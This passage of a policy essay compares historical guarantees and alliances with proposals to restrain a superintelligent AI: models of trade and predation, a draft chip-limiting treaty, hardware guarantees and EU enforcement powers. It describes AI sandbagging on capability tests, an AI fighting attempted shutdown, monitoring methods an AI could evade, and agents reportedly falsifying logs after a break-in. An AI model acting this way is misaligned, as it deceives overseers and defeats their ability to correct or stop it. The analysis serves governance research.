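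Dwyer objects that Walter counts a guarantee only if the promised force arrived. In Chad in 1979, three African states were to send a neutral force, but it did not come on schedule and the settlement collapsed. Walter lists Chad among the wars without a guarantee. She codes Vietnam the same way, although President Richard Nixon had privately promised South Vietnam's president that the United States would respond with full force if the North broke the 1973 agreement. Her coding suits the question of whether troops on the ground help, but a beneficiary deciding whether to disarm needs to know how often promised troops come.

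If Chad and Vietnam were counted as guarantees that failed, and Lebanon in 1976 as a settlement that failed, guaranteed negotiations would have succeeded five times out of eight and the others twice out of nine. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of guarantees about one time in nine. All three changes count against guarantees, so this is a pessimistic reading, but it shows how much the perfect record depends on how a few cases are classified.

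*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether settlements need forceful guarantees. El Salvador in 1992 and Guatemala in 1996 are good counter-examples. Rebels in both countries disarmed while monitored by a few hundred United Nations observers and police, who could not have protected them from the army, and neither war has resumed. Walter had warned that unarmed observers would achieve little, and she left El Salvador out only because its settlement had not yet lasted five years.

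Even in Nicaragua, which Walter counts as guaranteed, the guarantors sent 800 Venezuelan paratroopers and 260 unarmed peacekeepers to a country whose army had tens of thousands of soldiers. This small force may have worked as a trip wire. The two sides may also have no longer wanted to fight because their Cold War patrons were cutting off support.

El Salvador's rebels did have other protection. They gave up their weapons in stages while the government purged the officer corps and admitted former guerrillas to a new police force. This resembles Walter's finding about Sudan, with a stronger position taking the place of outside force. Her claim that guarantees are necessary is therefore too strong, at least if a guarantee means a promise to compel compliance. It remains plausible for wars like Zimbabwe's. Robert Mugabe, who led the rebels there, said he would rather have his side control the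 army and the white leader Ian Smith hold every seat in parliament than the reverse.

### How often allies keep their word

Alliances provide more cases than civil wars do, but estimates of how often states honour them vary widely. Early counts suggested that states joined their allies in war only about 25 per cent of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) examined what each state had promised in its treaties and found that states kept their commitments 74.5 per cent of the time between 1816 and 1944. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann 2018) extended the count to 2003 and found a rate of 50 per cent. The latest estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025), is that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two centuries.

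The share of alliance promises that states kept fell most sharply after 1945 for promises to defend an ally. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, uses Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data to put the share kept after 1945 at 13.95 per cent. Storm's case counts imply that states kept 36 of 59 such promises (61 per cent) before 1945 and 6 of 43 afterwards.

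Much of the disagreement comes from three choices that every such count has to make.

A researcher first has to decide what the states promised. The early studies treated any alliance as a promise to fight, but some treaties only oblige states to consult or stay neutral, and others apply only to particular enemies or regions. When India fought Pakistan in 1971, the United States had no duty under the Southeast Asia Treaty, because its promise covered only communist aggression. Promises to stay out of a war are also easier to keep than promises to join one, so the figures on defence are more relevant to guarantees.

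Researchers must also decide what counts as a test. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann include only wars between states with at least 500 battle deaths in a year. This excludes the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only time NATO has invoked Article 5. One war can also count more than once. When El Salvador and Honduras fought a four-day war in 1969, the United States had defence commitments to both. The data count this as two broken American promises, although Washington could hardly have fought on both sides. Chiba and colleagues likewise trace the low figure for multilateral alliances after 1945 to a few closely related cases.

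Finally, the researcher has to decide what counts as keeping the promise. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a promise as kept only if the state enters the war, committing at least 1,000 troops or suffering at least 100 battle deaths. In 1958 Chinese forces shelled Kinmen, an offshore island held by Taiwan. The United States sent warships and escorted supply convoys, and the crisis subsided. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code this as a broken promise because American forces did not join the fighting. Storm points out that the treaty required each party only to "act to meet the common danger" in accordance with its constitutional processes.

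By this method the United States kept none of its five tested alliance commitments between 1945 and 2003, which is hard to believe given how many allies have relied on it. Storm proposes also counting arms supplies and political support, but that could overstate how often guarantors keep their commitments. A guarantor that sends weapons but declines to fight may meet the terms of a vague treaty and still let the country it promised to protect be defeated.

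Alliances are an imperfect proxy for guarantees. An ally helps a state that usually has its own army and may one day help in return, whereas Romania's Jews could offer Britain nothing comparable. This suggests that guarantors break their commitments more often than allies do. But an alliance is usually invoked only after an attack, while a guarantor can sometimes succeed with a Council report or a threat to withhold recognition.

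The reasons states break alliances probably carry over better than the percentages. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states were more likely to break their promises when their power or policymaking process had changed since signing. Major powers and non-democracies also broke more of them, probably because they suffered less for it. This is discouraging for beneficiaries, because major powers are the ones strong enough to be useful guarantors. The finding about democracies is disputed. Nieman and Gibler argue that geopolitical circumstances and opportunities to renege explain reliability better than domestic institutions do.

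### Selection effects

All these rates depend on which promises states made and which of them anyone challenged. Neither is a random sample.

An aggressor prefers to attack a state whose allies will probably not defend it. In a hypothetical set of 100 alliances, 80 are solid and would hold 95 per cent of the time if challenged, while 20 are weak and would hold 20 per cent of the time. If aggressors challenge a tenth of the solid alliances and half of the weak ones, researchers will observe 18 tests. Allies will keep their word in about 53 per cent of those tests, even though 80 per cent of all 100 alliances would have held if challenged.

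Part of the drop after 1945 may have a similar cause, since nuclear weapons may have deterred attacks on the strongest alliances and left mostly the weaker ones to be tested. Storm calculates that wars tested 53 per cent of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19 per cent of those active from 1945 to 2003. NATO's record against other states is missing from the data because, under these rules, no war between states has tested it.

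*International Reputation and Alliance Portfolios* presents evidence that states tend to put unreliable partners into multilateral alliances, which dilute the risk. If so, multilateral promises may fail more often partly because less reliable states sign them. The same might be true of collective guarantees like Luxembourg's, whose guarantors included the likely invaders.

Guarantors also choose which conflicts to enter, and Dwyer found that they prefer those whose parties already seem to want a settlement. This preference would make guarantees look more effective than they are. Walter tried to account for it by examining the seventeen wars with negotiations separately, and the link between guarantees and success remained strong. But some talks are much closer to agreement than others, and she could not measure that directly. She also looked at whether the parties signed as soon as they had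 settled their political differences. In Uganda in 1985, the parties agreed to share power, but Britain and Canada declined to join the proposed peacekeeping force, and the accord collapsed.

There is also evidence of the opposite bias. Dwyer reports that Page Fortna studied 94 civil wars after the Cold War in which the sides had reached a ceasefire, and found that peacekeepers tended to go where peace was harder to keep, which would make them look less effective than they are. Both findings can be true, since the parties to a very dangerous conflict may still want to end it. Peacekeeping is also a wider category than guarantees.

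Some failures may also be missing from the record. Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, found that less reliable alliances deter fewer disputes, but argue that members of such alliances also tend to make concessions when challenged. A weak state that doubts its ally may give up territory before any war begins, in which case the data show no broken promise.

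Comparisons within a single case are less exposed to these problems because the parties stay the same. The best examples are Germany's treatment of Jews in Upper Silesia before and after 1937 and Romania's change of course on citizenship in 1919. Other things also changed in those years, but case selection cannot explain why the same state behaved differently when outside pressure changed.

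## What changes when the stronger party is a superintelligent AI

In most of the historical cases, somebody could have hurt the obligor if they had been willing to accept the losses. Britain could hardly reach the Armenian provinces, but even there Russia had an army across the border. A superintelligent AI might leave nobody able to hurt it, and sceptics about guardians can argue as follows.

1. A guarantee works only if someone can hurt the obligor for breaking its word.
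2. A superintelligent AI would be stronger than all human institutions together.
3. So once such an AI exists, no human body can guarantee anything against it.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality for AI, makes a similar point about law. Law depends on the state's power to compel, and a superintelligence might foresee and neutralise any attempt to restrain it, or manipulate the people in charge of doing so.

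Nobody had built a superintelligent AI by October 2026, and it might be hard to recognise one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that there are tests for superhuman skill at particular problems, such as chess, but none for superhuman performance in general. Forecasts of earlier milestones differ widely. The economist Henry Thompson cites two in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2043 when asked in 2020, and in 2033 when asked in June 2025. In a survey published in 2024, 2,778 AI researchers gave machines a 10 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A system that far exceeds the best humans could follow these milestones quickly or much later.

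### Whether only force can hold an obligor

A guarantor that cannot hurt the obligor can still have leverage over it by withholding something it needs. The powers' best leverage over Romania was their ability to withhold recognition, and people might likewise withhold something that an AI needs.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, combines both kinds of leverage in one model. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

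dependence + damage > need

Dependence is the share of the AI's output that it would lose without human cooperation. Damage is the loss people could inflict if relations broke down, as a share of what the AI could produce with all resources. Need is the share of all resources people require to live as well as before.

Suppose that AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them. If dependence is 0.3 and damage is 0.05, the sum is 0.35, which is above 0.25, so an acceptable bargain is possible, though an AI that bargains hard may still give people less. If dependence falls to 0.1, the sum is 0.15 and no acceptable bargain exists. Damage also shrinks as a share of the AI's output as the AI grows. Sabotage that destroys 5 units removes a quarter of its output when it can produce 20, but only half a per cent when it can produce 1,000.

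An obligor may also keep its word without a guarantor, as Finland has in Åland since 1946. An AI that cared about people would be an obligor of this kind, and alignment researchers, who try to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, aim to build one. People would need a guarantee if that research failed, or if they couldn't tell whether it had succeeded. In either case, a broader form of the sceptic's claim would still hold, that somebody must be able to hurt the AI or deny it something it needs.

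### Whether its superiority would be total, sudden and single

Strength in one respect may not carry over to another, as Britain found when its navy was of little use for defending landlocked Luxembourg. An AI might outthink every government and still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. Mohseni argues that this dependence would end once AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing, though he allows that it might not end if new tasks for people kept appearing. But *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) predicts that robots will be cheaper and more reliable than human labourers. On either view, AI would probably surpass human thinking some time before it could do without people. But an AI that could persuade or pay some people to keep its power stations running would not need the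 consent of the rest.

The speed of the change matters because people can use their leverage only while they have it. Goldstein warns that AI capabilities could rise in sudden jumps. A gradual change would give people time to act, as the great powers had before they recognised Romania, but only if people knew how far the change had gone.

Mohseni shows why they might not know. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, but such AIs are so rare that people would let one continue if it seemed unremarkable. A capable AI then gains by doing badly on tests. If continuing is worth 10 to it and the tests have a 0.4 chance of exposing the deception, hiding is worth 6, so the AI hides unless it would lose more than 6 by doing so. If the tests have a 0.9 chance of exposing it, hiding is worth only 1. An AI that cared about people would make the same calculation if it valued continuing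 to run, so concealment would not prove hostility. Researchers have already induced language models to underperform deliberately on such tests.

People who saw the change coming might also start the conflict themselves. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or shut it down, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would do at least as well by fighting people who trusted it as by cooperating with them, the only equilibrium is for people to attempt a shutdown and the AI to fight, which leaves both worse off than they would be in peace.

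The sceptic also pictures one AI that dominates everything. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes the economist Robin Hanson's objection that this assumes what needs explaining. A system becomes dominant only after it has outgrown all the others, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that developers don't know what their models can do before or during training, or for a while afterwards. This explains how an owner could miss the early signs, but not why rival developers would have nothing comparable. If several systems of similar strength existed, people might still be too weak to restrain any of them, but one AI could hurt another. The sceptic's conclusion would then hold for human institutions, but an AI might still be able to act as the guarantor.

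### Guardians who share the danger

The historical guarantors were outsiders, and they often failed because they were indifferent. Britain, for example, lost almost nothing when Romania denied citizenship to its Jews. Every human guardian against a superintelligent AI would have its own survival at risk, so it would have a strong motive to act but little ability to do so.

The enforcement condition can then hold while the compliance condition fails. Suppose a guardian's stake, S, is 1,000, its reputation, R, adds nothing, its chance of success, p, is only 0.01, and its loss from acting, C, is 5. In the enforcement condition, p × (S + R) is 10, which exceeds C, so the guardian acts. But resistance that is nearly sure to fail does the AI very little harm. If the AI expects to lose only 0.1, the expected penalty in the compliance condition is 0.1 even when detection and resistance are certain,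 and the AI breaks its word for any larger gain. The guardian would have kept its promise in Vattel's sense, because it did its best, but it would have protected nobody.

Most human guardians would grow weaker at the same time as the people they guard, unlike the outside armies Walter describes, which stay strong.

Humans would not all have the same interests either. Mohseni finds that if several similar groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A small group that alone controlled something essential, such as advanced chips, could do much better. In an example he computes, such a group stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI has no goodwill, whereas everyone else needs the AI's goodwill much earlier. The group would have a strong interest in keeping its leverage but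 might use it up for its own benefit, as Germany used up some of its leverage over Romania on railway bonds.

### Preventing such a system and guaranteeing against it

People who conclude that nobody could restrain a superintelligent AI often propose not building one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that AI systems smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. Much of it would depend on monitoring the specialised chips that developers need. They expect it to lead to a worldwide halt until researchers were justifiably confident that they could resume safely, which might take decades.

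*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model of competing superpowers to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium is in a state's own interest. This responds to the common objection that no state would stop while its rivals continued. The paper also quotes an October 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, which called for prohibiting development until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for it.

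The sceptical argument does not apply to these proposals because they bind companies and governments, which other governments can fine, sanction or attack. An agreement to prevent superintelligence is therefore close to the promises states have made to one another for centuries, and the historical record is directly relevant to it.

A ban on superintelligence differs from the historical guarantees in how much harm a single breach could do. Belgium regained its independence after four years of occupation, whereas a ban might fail permanently the first time someone evaded it. If the chance of a successful evasion were 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in thirty years would be about 45 per cent. Monitors would have to catch violators early, because punishing them afterwards would be too late. A ban also does not protect people from a superintelligent AI that someone builds despite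 it or after it ends. Barnett and Scher themselves list as one of its drawbacks that it is not a complete strategy.

People could also settle the terms before the AI becomes too strong. Mohseni shows that if the AI could bind itself to future terms, both sides could avoid halting a transition that might benefit them both. He argues that people should seek such commitments while they can still stop the transition, because afterwards the AI would set the terms. But the terms would be hard to enforce against an AI that may later outthink the enforcer. A second AI could enforce them, but people would then depend on how much that AI cares about them. A constraint built into the first AI would be a form of alignment.

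### Thompson's game of trade and theft

In Thompson's model, an AI gives human welfare no weight and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it through their government. The order of the payoffs in this table is Thompson's, but the numbers are invented.

| What happens | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
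|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | 1 | 5 |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | 10 | −8 |
| The AI steals and people punish it | −5 | −3 |

People would rather punish a theft and lose 3 than accept it and lose 8. The AI can work this out, so it trades. If people would lose 12 by punishing a theft, they would accept it, and the AI would steal. This is again the problem of losses from enforcement, but here people are guarding their own property.

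Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any human government to punish, which leaves no third party to enforce anything. He finds three other reasons why it might hold back.

**Escape.** Suppose several AIs of equal strength each control a territory, and people can move some of their production from one to another. The local AI can now also skim, taking enough to profit but not enough to make people leave. Say that stealing everything brings it 10 once, skimming brings 6 every year, and a territory that people have fled yields 2 a year. Trade still brings only 1, so the AI never trades. It skims if

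patience × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6

where patience is the value it puts on a unit of income next year compared with one now. The break-even point is 0.5. An AI with a patience of 0.9 values the stream of skimming at 60 and a theft followed by flight at 28, so it skims. With a patience of 0.3 the values are about 8.6 and 10.9, and it steals.

This depends on people finding a rival that takes less, as Thompson assumes they can. If the AIs agreed among themselves to take everything, people would have no reason to move.

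**A lasting stake.** Even when people have nowhere to go, an AI that dominates them may want them to stay productive. The economist Mancur Olson used this idea to explain why a settled autocrat taxes his subjects instead of robbing them. If the AI took everything, people would have little reason to produce more, so its later income would again fall to 2, even though nobody had left. With the same numbers, an AI with a patience of at least 0.5 taxes people 6 a year.

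Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against a safety proposal to build AI systems that care only about the short term. Its advocates think such systems would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown, but one that became dominant anyway would have more reason to take everything at once. His inference from lifespan is less secure than he suggests, because an AI that expected its developers or a rival to replace it next year might hurry even if its files could last much longer.

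**Payment in advance.** The hardest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from people and has no stake in their future. If they produce a large amount of zinc, the AI steals it, so they produce only what they need for themselves. Suppose the AI gains 0.5 from stealing this small amount, 3 from ignoring people and using its time elsewhere, and 4 from receiving zinc it has bought. It can get the larger supply only by paying first and waiting for people to produce it. If it values later delivery at 90 per cent of immediate delivery, the deal is worth 3.6, so it pays. At 60 per cent, the deal is worth 2.4, so it leaves people alone and they keep producing only what they need. Thompson adapted this from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

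The threat to withhold production works only if the AI can't force people to produce. Thompson treats enslavement as a case where the AI has a lasting stake in people, since a patient owner would feed, heal and educate them as long as this increased their output. He concludes that total confiscation happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient, all at the same time. Even if he is right, his model mostly gives people reason to expect survival under a self-interested ruler, which is much less than the guarantees to minorities were supposed to provide.

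### Whether the AI would need what people make

All three substitutes work only if the AI wants future human output. Suppose the AI can seize the zinc mines and run them with its own machines, earning 8 a year instead of 2. Taxing people still brings in 6 a year. The condition for restraint becomes patience × (10 − 8) ≥ 4, which no patience below 1 can satisfy. With a patience of 0.9, taxation is worth 60 and seizure 82. Greater patience now makes seizure more attractive, because a more patient AI puts more value on the extra future income from replacing people.

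Escape and lost production restrain a ruler who wants the people as well as the land, but some historical obligors did not want the people they were obliged to protect. The departure of large numbers of Jews from Romania did not make the government treat the rest better, since many Romanian politicians were glad to see them go. The Bosnian Serb leadership wanted Srebrenica without its Bosniaks.

Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain by specialising even if one of them is better at everything. An AI might mine zinc more efficiently than people, but gain more by using its computing power for interstellar engineering and leaving the zinc to them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, accepts the arithmetic and illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30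 buns. Trade cuts the labour needed from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 to 45 in the less productive one.

But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep their land. Yudkowsky objects that the stronger party may gain more by taking the weaker party's land or sunlight than by trading for what the weaker party produces with them. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them.

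*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* disputes the comparison with horses. It argues that people, unlike horses, can specialise, trade with AI systems and invent new ways of fitting into automated production, and that they would control the wealth automation creates. The point about wealth assumes that somebody still protects human property, and a guarantee would have to secure that protection. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* makes the narrower reply that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not whether the pay is enough to live on.

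Thompson's model has received little published discussion. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), reprinted the abstract and welcomed the paper as a start to a literature, without assessing the argument. Mohseni's paper is probably the closest to a rebuttal, though it does not cite Thompson. In his model, AIs that compete for human partners will bid up to the value of what people contribute, but no more. If people contribute a tenth of an AI's output, competition can win them at most a tenth of the resources, however many AIs are bidding, and if they contribute nothing, the highest bid is zero.

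The two models use different standards, so they conflict less than they seem to. Thompson asks whether people escape total predation, and Mohseni asks whether they live at least as well as before AI. A population that an AI taxes heavily for centuries could pass Thompson's test and fail Mohseni's. Thompson and Mohseni do disagree about how long people will have something to sell, and neither model can settle that.

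Mohseni accepts that an AI that needed nothing from people might leave them alone if it could get everything it wanted without touching what they have, but an AI with open-ended goals could outbid them for land, energy and materials without ever attacking them. Sparing them might require the AI to give up very little. Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, but he compares asking the AI for that light to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which he can easily afford and has no reason to give. He also argues that if an AI were content with less and stopped at a modest level of effort, the company that made it would build a more ambitious one.

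Thompson briefly addresses the self-sufficient AI in his conclusion. He says it would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect, as a factory harms its neighbours with smoke. People might then pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But he does not explain what they could offer an AI that has no use for anything they own or make.

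## States and coalitions of states as guardians

Once an AI needed nothing that people own or make, a government would have no more to offer it than anyone else. Most plans for states as guardians therefore apply earlier, while companies and other governments are still the ones that have to keep their commitments.

### Fear of the technology and the wish to lead

An AI that escaped human control would endanger every state, so states should have a much stronger interest in keeping this promise than Britain had in keeping its promise to Romania. But a government may also believe that the first country to control such a system will dominate the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) accepts that belief and argues that it makes racing to build the system foolish. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, rivals might attack the project before it was finished. A hurried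 project would be more likely to lose control of the system, and even a controlled system would let a handful of people overturn their own country's constitution.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, a game in which each side likes joint restraint best but prefers to race if the other races. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table gives the 2 to the state that held back, which must be a slip, since restraint would then be the best choice whatever the rival did.) If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected value of restraint is 10q and that of racing is 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is better whenever q exceeds one-ninth, or about 11 per cent, so even poor verification could provide enough trust.

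The result depends on governments placing a low value on racing while their rival holds back. If a government thought it could control the system and valued dominance at 12, it would race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build, which is a far harder standard for verification to meet.

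In November 2026, US President Donald Trump spoke of both cooperation and competition with China on AI. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, he said that "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, "may be too super" and that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cites CBS News.

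### Acting while states still have the power

The most detailed proposal for acting early comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Barnett and Scher's agenda. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty is meant to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous system, because training is easier to police than use. Once an AI can do great harm merely by running, inspectors have to know what every copy of it is doing. An AI that could do AI research might also find ways to train its successors with fewer chips.

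Governments can still control advanced chips because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. This leverage will shrink as more countries build chip industries and perhaps secret data centres.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, others would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect that the two countries could bring in nearly every other state, but concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

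### What the draft agreement would forbid

The draft limits training, the computation that sets an AI model's internal parameters. It measures training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ FLOP | banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors on site both consent |
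| Less than 10²² FLOP | free |

The top limit is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so it would forbid new models of a size already common in 2025. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

States would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

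The draft would also ban some AI research, though Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a week's training on sixteen unmonitored chips could match a run that the draft would ban today.

Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. Governments would then not have to argue about intent, as they did over whether to call the killings in Rwanda genocide.

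### Who could accuse whom

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both Council members accepted it.

A challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site, would also need the Council's consensus. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American site, much as an accused government could obstruct the League Council. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a safer default because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

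The draft makes up for some of this. Each of the two powers would receive everything the technical body learned, run its own intelligence effort, and have inspectors at the other's larger training runs. In practice, each would enforce the other's compliance by threatening to resume racing. Krasner and Froats call this kind of arrangement a contract, and contracts have a better record than imposed promises. Countries that joined under pressure would be in a position closer to Poland's under the minority treaties.

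Other states could join the Council's debates by invitation but would have no vote. Ordinary people would have standing only as whistleblowers. The draft would give them confidential channels, cancel any contract that silenced them, and offer asylum to them and their families. League petitioners had no such protection, but like them, whistleblowers could only provide information, and the Council would decide what to do with it.

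### What a hidden project could do

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 would be difficult. At the speed they assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. The low limit therefore leaves a safety margin if monitors miss some cheating, as long as research does not make training much more compute-efficient.

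Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on this work but expect less trouble with superintelligence, since a project to build it would need enormous data centres and would stand apart from civilian AI. This seems optimistic, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell AI services and may use the same data centres for both.

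### Devices in place of a trusted third party

Two states that trust neither each other nor any neutral body might trust a machine that both have examined. A *hardware-enabled guarantee* is a rule that a device on or beside an AI chip checks and enforces. In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues proposed a version consisting mainly of a separate processor that monitors the chip's operation and a sealed enclosure that protects against tampering. The design would be public so that rivals could check it.

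Such a device would remove the weakness behind most of the abandoned guarantees, because it would apply the rule without weighing whether enforcement was worthwhile. The chance of enforcement after detection, e, could then be close to 1.

No device yet exists that rival states could rely on. Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably defeat the security features of current chips. They adopt an earlier estimate that developing devices able to resist a capable state cheating in secret would take two to five years. Until then, they want inspectors on site or the chips switched off.

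That estimate assumes the cheater is human. An AI able to subvert the devices would be harder to counter. Each method also has its own gap.

| Method | What it does | What it could not do against such an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning declared work | confirms that a job matches its description | reveal a job that nobody declared, or a hidden purpose in a permitted one |
| Sensors for power, heat and network traffic | show whether chips are working as they would in training | recognise forbidden work disguised as ordinary use |
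| Slow connections between chips | make large-scale training impractical | stop an AI that already exists from planning or doing research |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed case | blocks forbidden work and reports on the chip's use | enforce anything after the AI found a flaw in its code or stole its keys |
| Remote shutdown | disables chips that inspectors cannot verify | reach copies on unmonitored chips, or act if the AI deceived the people in charge |
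| Cameras and inspectors | show where the chips are and who handles them | see what a computation means, or resist skilled persuasion |

AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence have already tried to mislead their monitors. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

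Identical devices also share the same flaws. If three different methods each had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 8,000. But a million chips carrying the same device would have a 5 per cent chance of all failing together. An AI that could look for weaknesses in every method at once would make even the failures of different methods less independent. These devices could help states stop one another from building a superintelligent AI, but they offer much weaker protection against one that already exists.

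### The cost of stopping a violator

Scher and colleagues would begin enforcement with diplomacy, sanctions and export controls, and let states go on to disrupt a dangerous project by other means. They would also reward membership by letting only members buy AI chips. The chips last just a few years, so members would need to keep replacing them. Chipmaking machines give a longer advantage, and a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave, so selling the machines would require the Council's consensus.

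Katzke and Futerman think that states would rarely need to use force. They reject Yudkowsky's view, published in *Time* in 2023, that governments must be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They argue that if leaders understood how dangerous a race would be, no state would want to start one while it had some confidence that the others would not, and the prospect of war might deter any state that still wanted to.

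This means that G, the gain from a breach in the compliance condition, is close to zero or negative. The argument does not apply to a leader who believes his own scientists can control the system, or to a company that escapes its government's notice. A later government may also see the danger differently, as Germany's did with Belgian neutrality.

Shared awareness could still make enforcement credible. Suppose a guarantor's stake is 100 and a strike on a data centre has a 0.5 chance of success, so acting is worth 50. The guarantor would act against a weak state if it expected to lose 10 by doing so, but not against a nuclear power if it expected to lose 80. If its leaders came to see the danger as twice as great, acting would be worth 100 and the threat against the nuclear power would become credible. The same belief would make war more likely if the intelligence were wrong.

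### Whether a leading state could promise restraint

A state that built a superintelligent AI and kept control of it would be like Russia in Poland after 1768, with no higher authority to restrain it. Its rivals would want it to promise in advance not to use the system to dominate them. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment can change a state's choices when its survival is at stake. Verification can show what a state is doing now but not what it will do once it is dominant.

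The more believable promises would leave other countries able to retaliate. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prioritize nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. A leading state could similarly promise not to use AI to locate rivals' submarines or disable their command systems. Rivals might notice new submarine-hunting fleets, but a plan for a cyberattack would be much harder to detect. The draft agreement has two other useful tools, a cap on chip production and rival inspectors who can veto training.

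A guarantor exploits its position when the benefit (B) exceeds the probability of retaliation (q) times the damage it would do (D). If dominance is worth 8 to the leading state, and it faces a 0.5 chance of retaliation that would do 20 in damage, the expected penalty is 10 and it holds back. If its AI can halve the damage, the expected penalty falls to 5 and it pursues dominance. Promises of restraint are therefore worth most while the lead is small. They also bind a government whose officials might lose power to whoever controls the AI.

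### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's limit, counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

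The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Firms that build products on a model may complain to the Commission, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger.

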